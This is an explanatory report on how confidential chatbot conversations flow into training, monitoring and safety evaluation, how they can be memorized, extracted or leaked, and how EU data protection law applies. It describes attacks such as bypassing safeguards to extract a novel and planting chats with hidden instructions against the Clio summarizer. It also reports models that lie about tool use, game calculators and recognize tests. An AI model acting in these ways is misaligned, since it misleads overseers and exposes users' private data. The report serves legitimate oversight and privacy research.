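# Memorization and extraction of confidential training data as a problem for AI oversight

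## How confidential conversations enter a model and how they can leak

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, some of which comes from their users. A model can retain passages of this text and later reproduce them for a stranger. This is a problem for privacy and also for AI oversight, the work of checking and correcting how AI systems behave, because overseers learn most from real conversations, many of which contain confidential information.

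Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. He has not told his employer. He adds that his brother refuses to take the genetic test, then asks whether he can safely double the dose of one of his medicines. The chatbot's developer could use this conversation to train the next model to answer such questions better and to check whether the present model gave dangerous advice. Both are good reasons to keep the text and look at it, but both uses take it beyond the original conversation.

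### From the chat window to the training set

Parts of a conversation may reach outsiders while the user is still chatting, because many chatbot sites carry tracking scripts, small programs supplied by advertising and analytics companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to such companies and nine sent users' prompts word for word. The site generates these titles from what the user typed, so a script that would collect a headline on a news site can collect a summary of, for example, the user's illness on a chatbot site. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversation content, 11 also sent the user's email address.

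The developer stores the conversation. OpenAI keeps consumer chats on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. When a user clears a chat, the company deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and unlinked it from the account, or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. De-identification removes names, account links and similar details, but does not formally guarantee that nobody can work out who wrote the text. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, that company also deletes chats within 30 days, but it may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user has allowed training. It may also keep chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. De-identification would remove the man's name but probably leave the disease, the brother and the secret kept from the employer, and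 a colleague might recognize him from those details.

Next, programs called classifiers score messages for signs of misuse. They can detect some kinds of misuse only by comparing many messages. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly altered versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for no retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the need to compare messages as a reason. A classifier could plausibly flag an innocent question about doubling a dose, which would mean longer storage and perhaps a human reader.

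Employees and contractors read users' chats more often than many users suppose. Anthropic bars its employees from reading chats by default, except when users submit them as feedback or when it needs to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI allows access to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. For this last purpose, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Part of their job was to make the chatbot less sycophantic, which is alignment work in the ordinary sense. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information beforehand but admits that some gets through.

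Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user may live. The article also notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the redaction model can miss uncommon identifiers. Both details bear on the man with Huntington's, because a rare disease in a known region is an uncommon identifier.

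The conversation can pass from review into training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on consumer conversations unless users opt out, and it may still train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user's setting allows it.

Information from the conversation can also end up, in less detail, in an aggregate summary, which describes and counts a group of conversations and which analysts read instead of the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of that name, which produces such summaries from millions of chats with Claude.

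### What training does with the text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that determine these probabilities are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. During pretraining, a program goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text but is a poor assistant.

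Post-training improves the model. Supervised fine-tuning continues adjusting the model's weights, now using example prompts with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, people or programs score them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. The examples, prompts and ratings that shape the model's behavior in this way are called alignment data. The Huntington's conversation could enter this data as an example with a corrected reply, or as a prompt with a contractor's rating.

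Training mostly produces general skill, but it also encodes some specific passages in the model's weights. This is called memorization, and it leads the model to assign those passages unusually high probability. Extraction is getting a model to output a training sequence, word for word or nearly so. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) stress in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model may have memorized a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out. This can happen because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole passage comes out about 60 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it comes out about once in 200 attempts, although 0.9 may still be far higher than the model would give to tokens in similar text it had never seen.

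Membership inference is judging from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. It can do harm even if the model reveals none of the record's text. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a model on conversations with Huntington's patients, anyone who learns that a person's conversation was among them also learns that person's diagnosis. Unlearning is changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular data. It is needed because people may delete their data after a model has been trained on it. Anthropic tells users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but that the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

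Models can reproduce text they were trained on, even though their weights are numbers and contain no documents. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to output almost all of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. They recovered about four percent of the book from GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* denies that its models store or retain copies of their training data, and compares them to a teacher who explains ideas without reproducing the books. This is right about the file format, but it doesn't rule out leaks. OpenAI itself removes duplicate content from its training data to reduce the risk that its models repeat it, which would be unnecessary if models could not repeat what they were trained on.

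The book results show that a model's weights can hold long exact passages, but do not establish that they hold any given chat. A famous novel appears on the web many times, in whole and in quotation, while a private chat may enter the training data only once.

### Three kinds of leak

Confidential conversations can leak through the trained weights, through a monitoring system's reports, or through a breach of the stored logs. Which route the text takes is the most important distinction for anyone judging a claim of safety.

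Confidential data can leak through a model's weights only if the model has memorized it and someone can extract it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists conditions that earlier experiments linked to more memorization or easier extraction: rare or unique sequences, duplicated examples, larger models, and longer prompts. The Huntington's conversation has unusual wording, which raises the risk, but it probably occurs only once in the training data, which lowers it. Post-training data can also be extracted. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the formatting marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the models produced text very close to examples from their own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The two models whose training data they could check were open models, which let the user control that formatting. The examples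 they display are mathematics problems, not medical histories, but the mechanism carries over to confidential conversations.

A developer's monitoring reports can leak confidential chats even if no model has been trained on them. This happens when a model summarizes a group of chats and includes confidential details from one of them. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider can cause this deliberately. Using a local copy of the monitoring system Clio and invented patients, they planted chats similar enough to a target's chat to be placed in the same group. The planted chats contained hidden instructions telling the summarizing model to include the target's details. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the disease in up to 65 percent of cases, and they were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it.

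The third kind of leak is an ordinary breach, which requires neither memorization nor clever prompting. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the outlet Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to the AI platform 302.ai. The bucket held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious party accessed the files.

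A company the user has never heard of may also hold the logs. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that an incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some chats with the AI in Notion, a note-taking program.

The longer a company keeps messages, the more text a breach can expose. At a steady flow of messages, a store that keeps everything for five years holds about sixty times as much text as one that keeps it for 30 days. Shorter retention helps only if the company actually practices it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos sent out about two million prompts containing fake secrets and found that attackers had used secrets from prompts sent to three providers, including some prompts with a flag requesting zero retention.

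The remedies therefore differ. Deleting the log protects the man against the next breach, but it doesn't change a model that has already trained on his words or a summary that somebody has already published.

### Who can see what

The user sees his own conversation and a page of settings, but not the contractor, the tracking company or the supplier's servers. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, sorted some 30,000 posts about security and privacy from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. About 44 percent concerned what data the platforms collect and 22.5 percent how they use it. Only 9.5 percent concerned how long the platforms keep data, although a breach can expose more when more has been kept.

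The brother is in a worse position. He may never have used a chatbot, and he has no account, no setting to switch off and no conversation to delete. Removing the link to the user's account does not protect him, because the text still records that he is at risk of a fatal disease and does not want to know.

The developer holds the logs, account records and weights, so it can in principle see everything, but it divides access among its staff, and a well-run company records who opened what. The overseer is whoever has to judge the system's conduct, such as a safety employee, a hired reviewer, an outside auditor or possibly a regulator. Overseers see what the developer gives them, which may be flagged chats, redacted chats or only summaries. Overseers outside the companies usually see less because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a handful of labs hold the data on real use.

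Attackers differ in what they already know and what they can see and do. One has only a chat account, while another has downloaded the weights of an open model and can query it indefinitely. A third can read published summaries and plant chats, and a fourth has the password to the log store. A colleague who knows a user's age and has noticed his tremor can learn more from a vague summary than a stranger could. A claim that some use of conversations is "safe" therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what counts as harm.

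### The conflict

Overseers need to see unusual and sensitive conversations, which are also the most harmful to expose. Dangerous medical advice appears in conversations with sick people, and a chatbot's worst conduct toward someone in despair appears in conversations where that person confided in it. The unusual details that make a case instructive also identify the person. Most conversations don't pose this problem. A request for a pancake recipe, for example, teaches an overseer almost nothing and would embarrass nobody if it leaked.

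When Anthropic announced its tool Clio in 2024, it named scale and privacy as the two main obstacles to understanding how people use its models, and said that scale makes comprehensive safety monitoring hard. One of Clio's privacy protections can also hinder that monitoring. The tool discards any group of chats below a minimum size, which might be 50. This keeps the man with Huntington's disease out of the report, but if the model had recommended a lethal dose to only ten users, they would be left out too.

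## What confidential conversations add to safety evaluation

Before using confidential conversations for oversight, a developer should check whether the task needs them. It can write test prompts, or have a model write them, so that no real person appears in the data. It can also use public conversations such as those in WildChat, a dataset of about one million chatbot conversations whose users agreed to their release. The most direct evidence of what these substitutes miss comes from OpenAI. In June 2026 it published a method for forecasting a new model's behavior by testing it on old private conversations, and compared the forecasts with how the model behaved after release.

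### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from conversations with a model already in use and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The company's unreleased candidate model then writes the next reply. If the researchers picked the question about the dose from the man with Huntington's disease, the new model would see everything he had written up to that question and answer it afresh.

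An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has catalogued, and the researchers add anything it finds to their list. For each item, they write fixed instructions for a grader, another model that checks whether a reply shows that fault. They use the rate at which the fault occurs as their forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

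The method simulates a single reply per conversation, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and software removed account identifiers and identifying details beforehand. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore provide little evidence about some of the most confidential material, such as a contract that a lawyer uploads.

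Replaying a conversation does not train the model on it. The model's weights stay the same, so the replay gives later users no way to extract the man's words from the model. That protection ends if the developer turns a conversation that went badly into a training example, which is a natural way to address a fault. Some of the same conversations may also have entered a model's weights through other training, since OpenAI sampled only users who allow it. The old conversation, the new reply and the grader's notes also remain on the developer's servers, where a breach could expose them.

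### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misconduct. Some are forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are deceit, such as inventing the result of a web search. They compared deployment simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other reused the previous model's rate for each kind of misconduct.

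Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts predicted seven (54 percent). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had any failures on the test set, so it could not predict a direction. When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was correct on 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

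Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. This is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who knew only which faults are common in every model and which are rare would also score well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error, which is easier to interpret. It is a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7.

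Assuming no change proved hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse under the rule that the team had registered in advance. It won in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 where it moved less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will move, so a developer can't simply reserve the simulation for those. A few of the categories show how mixed the results were:

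| Fault, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Because these were the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors did come from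 the simulation, and with a perfect one the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Fresher private data would not have fixed the worst error, but better engineering might have.

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that the same audit, run on a simulated deployment, would have revealed it before that release. This is only one success, because they knew of no other new kind of misconduct in the period, and the case was easy because calculator hacking was fairly common.

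For exact rates, the evidence of an advantage over Challenging Prompts is also weaker than it first appeared. The researchers revised their pipeline after GPT-5.4 came out but before looking at the outcomes, and later found that they had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates. Correcting these estimates raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and the researchers decline to call the result confirmatory.

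Both of the simpler forecasts also depend on private conversations. Challenging Prompts consists of them, and a developer can assume that a rate will stay the same only after measuring it in real traffic. Replay's failure to beat that assumption suggests that replay adds little to a developer's existing measurements when a new model behaves much like the old one. It is not an argument for doing without private data.

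OpenAI now uses the method routinely. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5 on its own traffic gave median errors of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the pipeline too much since then. Forecasts that nobody can check afterwards are much less useful to outsiders who have to judge a developer's claims.

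### Whether models notice the test

Models often recognize invented test prompts, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9 to 100 percent.

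This is strong evidence that those evaluations are poor forecasts of everyday behavior, but weaker evidence against synthetic data in general. The classifier's written reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The six groups did not include synthetic chats written to look like ordinary ones, and those might do better.

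A model may also suspect that it is being tested when the prompts are real. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The comparison with the original traffic is rough because several models produced it. Still, the close match from June does not hold for every model and setting. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73, and a gap of similar size remained after OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown awareness of being tested.

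### WildChat as a public substitute

WildChat provides real conversations without requiring access to private logs. Its creators collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the de-identified transcripts. The conversations are old and mostly short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two of the OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 of them, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misconduct in those replies with the rates in private traffic.

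WildChat predicted real rates better than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues found that its predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical error would give estimates of about 4 or 24 with WildChat and about 6 or 18 with private data. WildChat also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, although the original conversations predate that behavior.

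Some forecasts are worse than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of predictions made from WildChat fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so the prediction for any single fault could still be seriously wrong. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance, but a developer would not want to base a release decision on it.

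Performance was much worse for faults connected with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as browsers and code editors. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work. Errors in these six were about 37 times larger than in the rest. The exact multiple deserves little weight, because the researchers also give a mean error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must rest on different measures of error. But a separate statistical test also found the six categories significantly worse. The reason is that people chatting with GPT-3.5 in 2023 were not asking it to do agent tasks such as repairing a code repository.

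For ordinary chat, then, an evaluator can reasonably start with public data and accept estimates that are off by a factor of two or three. Reducing that factor to 1.75 is a modest gain that will seldom justify handling confidential conversations if the question is only whether a fault is common or rare. Public data also seems to suffice for ranking models by general conduct. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with that of Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations. GPT-5.4 may favor OpenAI models when judging, and repeating the exercise with o3 does not remove that doubt, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

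The case for private data is much stronger for agents, because the public substitute fails for them. Realistic tests of agents also require confidential material beyond the conversation itself. An unreleased model might leak information or delete files if it were tested on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated run mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool use, and read-only access to network services. They did this with the work of OpenAI's own employees. Doing the same for a hospital or a law firm would mean copying much of its working environment.

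Private conversations can also be used, with little exposure, to check the public substitute. Sheahan and Carroll could state WildChat's error only because they had at least about 200,000 private conversations per model to compare it with, and they published only rates and statistical comparisons from those conversations. Outside evaluators, who generally cannot get private logs, could then use the public dataset with some idea of how far to trust it. They would also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders can read. Hiding this reasoning raised the mean error for misalignment from 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

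### How many conversations a rare failure takes

Evaluators need more conversations to detect rarer failures. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Sheahan and Carroll's example of 100,000 conversations and a failure rate of 0.003 percent, the expected number of failures is three, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance requires 3/*p* conversations. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, that is 30 million conversations, and a sample of one million would miss the failure about nine times out of ten.

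Seeing a failure once also doesn't establish its rate. With three expected cases, the actual count could easily be one or five. For the audit of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues counted on the audit to recognize a new kind of misconduct only after ten sightings. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, the rarest failure they could expect to catch again had a rate of about 0.003 percent, or 20 cases on average. They also assumed, optimistically, that the audit never overlooks anything that appears ten times.

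Graders' mistakes matter more as the failure gets rarer. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms in 100,000 conversations, alongside the three real cases. A person or a second model would have to check them all.

An evaluator needs far fewer conversations if it chooses them well. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about the dose of a medicine, and that the model gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 such conversations. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a case, the evaluator would need three million conversations sampled at random, but only 3,000 if it sampled only dosage questions. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of oversampling, with a statistical correction afterwards, as a future improvement. Oversampling would greatly reduce the number of people whose conversations the developer uses, but nearly all of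 those people would be discussing their health.

Evaluators still need invented prompts to test for very rare and severe failures, because they can write the dangerous situation directly instead of waiting for it to turn up in real conversations. Old conversations also contain no examples of uses that emerged later. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for very long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access to the model.

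### Failures nobody was looking for

Private conversations also record how users reacted to a bad reply. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI used these reactions to search millions of conversations for faults without listing in advance what to look for. Judge models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it. They explain the fault, quote the evidence, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

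Some of these faults would be hard to find any other way. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data but did not make clear whether it should delete whole rows. ChatGPT assumed that it should and provided no backup. Nothing in the reply was obviously wrong, and the damage became visible only when the user reported that the macro had erased all the data. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to keep working in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

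Neither substitute helps much here, because an invented user's annoyance reflects only what its author thought would annoy people, and WildChat's users were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show the user's reaction either. A developer probably has to look at current conversations to find unanticipated failures in its current model.

The method can miss high-stakes errors because its search begins with a user who becomes unhappy. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes caught faults that users seemed not to notice. But if ChatGPT wrongly assured the man with Huntington's disease that he could double his dose, he might well thank it and leave, and the search would miss the error.

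## Consent, retention and data protection law

A developer that needs private conversations for oversight must still establish that it is allowed to use them. That depends on the terms its users accepted and, in Europe, on data protection law, which may apply to the trained model as well as to the conversation logs.

### What users have agreed to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train on consumer conversations, but they get permission in different ways. OpenAI trains on conversations unless the user opts out. Its *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* promises that opting out keeps new conversations out of training, but makes no such promise about older ones. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If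 a user later turns training off, Anthropic also excludes their earlier chats from future training.

Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether the company saves a user's chats with its chatbot Gemini and whether it trains on them. In the May 2026 version of its privacy hub, Google says it may still use chats when the setting is off to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. It also says that activity settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

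The companies keep consumer chats for very different periods:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
| Copies that can outlast deletion | De-identified training data, up to 5 years | Chats already de-identified and unlinked from the account | Chats that a human has reviewed, up to 3 years |
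| Private mode | No training on incognito chats | No training on temporary chats | Storage for up to 72 hours with activity off (2025 terms) |

Google said in March 2025 that it stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account, so deleting the chat history does not delete them. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, still found this clause in May 2026. If a chat is flagged for misuse, Anthropic may keep the classifier's scores for seven years, much longer than it keeps the chat itself.

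Business customers get stronger protection than consumers. OpenAI does not train on data from its business, education and API customers by default, and Google makes a similar commitment for Workspace, its business suite. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that gave outside researchers summaries of Claude usage but excluded business customers. Overseers therefore learn mostly from consumer data, and may see little of how models behave in hospitals and law firms. But if a lawyer pastes a client's contract into a personal ChatGPT account, the contract gets only consumer protection, and the client has no say in how it is used.

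### The legal ground for training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids processing personal data without a legal ground. Consent is one such ground, but the man with Huntington's disease can consent only for himself, and his conversation also contains personal data about his brother.

A developer may instead rely on a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains three conditions for this in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI (EDPB, 2024). The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. People also keep a right to object.

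The necessity condition makes the comparison between private and public conversations legally relevant. When a developer wants to use personal data to avoid bias and errors, the EDPB asks whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough. WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, would often be enough for rough estimates about ordinary chat, but not about agents.

The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent; a legitimate interest is not enough. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This could apply to chatbot conversations, since any large sample will include details of someone's illness.

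These rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. According to *AI* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group campaigning against the change, the member states' text would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data for AI. noyb argues that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states also back an exception, with safeguards, for sensitive data in AI development.

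However, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused to narrow the definition of personal data. Their position would therefore make training easier to justify without settling whether a trained model contains personal data. In late October, Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and on November 17 the page *Digitaler Omnibus*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, still described the changes as planned. The existing rules apply until the institutions agree.

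### Whether a trained model contains personal data

In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. Its weights record relationships between tokens, which are fragments of text that identify nobody by themselves. On this view, people can demand access, correction or erasure for personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully.

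The EDPB reached a different conclusion that December. Its opinion states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in encoded form. It therefore wants regulators to judge each model separately. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone will extract the data from the weights or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, through queries. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

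The likelihood must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. The EDPB does not define "insignificant" with a number. A model fails the test if an attacker can easily recover 0.01 percent of the conversations in its training data, even if the rest never come out. The test also covers probabilistic extraction. A passage that appears once in 200 attempts may look safe to someone typing prompts by hand, but a short script can make 200 attempts in minutes.

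Regulators may expect less testing of an internal model than of one anyone can download, though they should also consider what would happen if the internal model leaked. The developer must document its threat model, its tests and their results. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The EDPB's view fits the technical evidence better. Like model weights, a compressed file contains no readable sentences, but compressing a medical record doesn't make it anonymous. The near-complete novel that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows that weights can store some texts in a similar way. Hamburg's argument is more plausible for a conversation that left no recoverable trace, but the EDPB's test already allows for that case. The EDPB also tells national regulators to take the utmost account of its opinion, whereas Hamburg published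 a discussion paper, though only the courts can settle the question.

### Three criteria for anonymity

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so its scope depends on what counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on July 7, updates the regulators' criteria from 2014. The public consultation ends on October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

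The first criterion, No Record Isolation, requires that the data contain no combination of attributes unique to one person. The Huntington's transcript probably fails it even without a name, because few if any other users share its combination of the disease, a brother who refuses the test and an employer who doesn't know. The second, No Linkage, requires that nobody can match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere, such as a post in a patients' forum.

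The third, No Inference, matters most for models, which rarely contain separate records. It requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns an identifiable person. It is meaningful if it relies on the data, could not have come from general knowledge and could affect that person's rights or interests.

The EDPB offers a way to check whether a conclusion about a person comes from their records or from knowledge about people in general. It compares what a company releases with what the same process would have produced without that person's records. For a language model, this means comparing two models, one trained with the records and one without. If the conclusion follows equally well from both, it comes from general knowledge. Both models might output, for example, that the brother of someone with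 Huntington's has about a one-in-two chance of having inherited it. Only the model trained on the person's conversations could reveal that this particular brother refuses to be tested. Developers cannot retrain a large model once for every user, so they have to approximate this comparison.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the holder must examine whether anyone could actually single a person out. An attack needs to succeed against only one person, but the attacker's confidence also matters. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all of an organization's employees but gets only one right and cannot tell which, so the attack does not count as successful. In the attack on Clio by Annamalai and colleagues, by contrast, the attackers were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found a patient's disease.

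Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. Hospital records without names may be anonymous for an independent research institute but personal for the hospital, which can still identify the patients. A contractor working on a company's behalf has to treat data as personal if it is personal for the company. So if OpenAI could still work out who wrote a chat, the chat is also personal data for the contractors who rate it, even though they see no username.

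Under the draft, companies should also avoid calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if the people it describes remain identifiable. Anthropic and OpenAI both use "de-identified" for chats they keep, which would conflict with the draft wherever the remaining details still identify the writer.

### What changes when someone extracts the data

While a model counts as anonymous, its developer can copy, sell or publish it without regard to the GDPR. If a researcher shows that simple prompts extract a man's name and diagnosis, the model counts as containing personal data. The developer then needs a legal ground for keeping and running it, and the man can ask for access, correction or erasure. If the claim of anonymity depended on keeping the weights secret and they leaked, the developer must also consider whether it has to report a breach.

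One person's data may be enough to bring a whole model under data protection law. Under the draft guidelines, a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal records counts as personal unless the holder treats the two separately. The EDPB does not explain how this applies to model weights, but a developer would struggle to separate one person's contribution from the rest.

Anthropic states that deleted chats remain in models already trained. If those models are anonymous, the company owes the user nothing further regarding them. If they are not, a valid erasure request could extend to the weights, even if the developer has no practical way to remove the data, though the right to erasure has exceptions. An output filter would only partly address such a request, because it makes the data harder to obtain through queries but leaves it in the weights. The law is simpler for chats and saved memories,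 which, as Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, typically sit in searchable storage.

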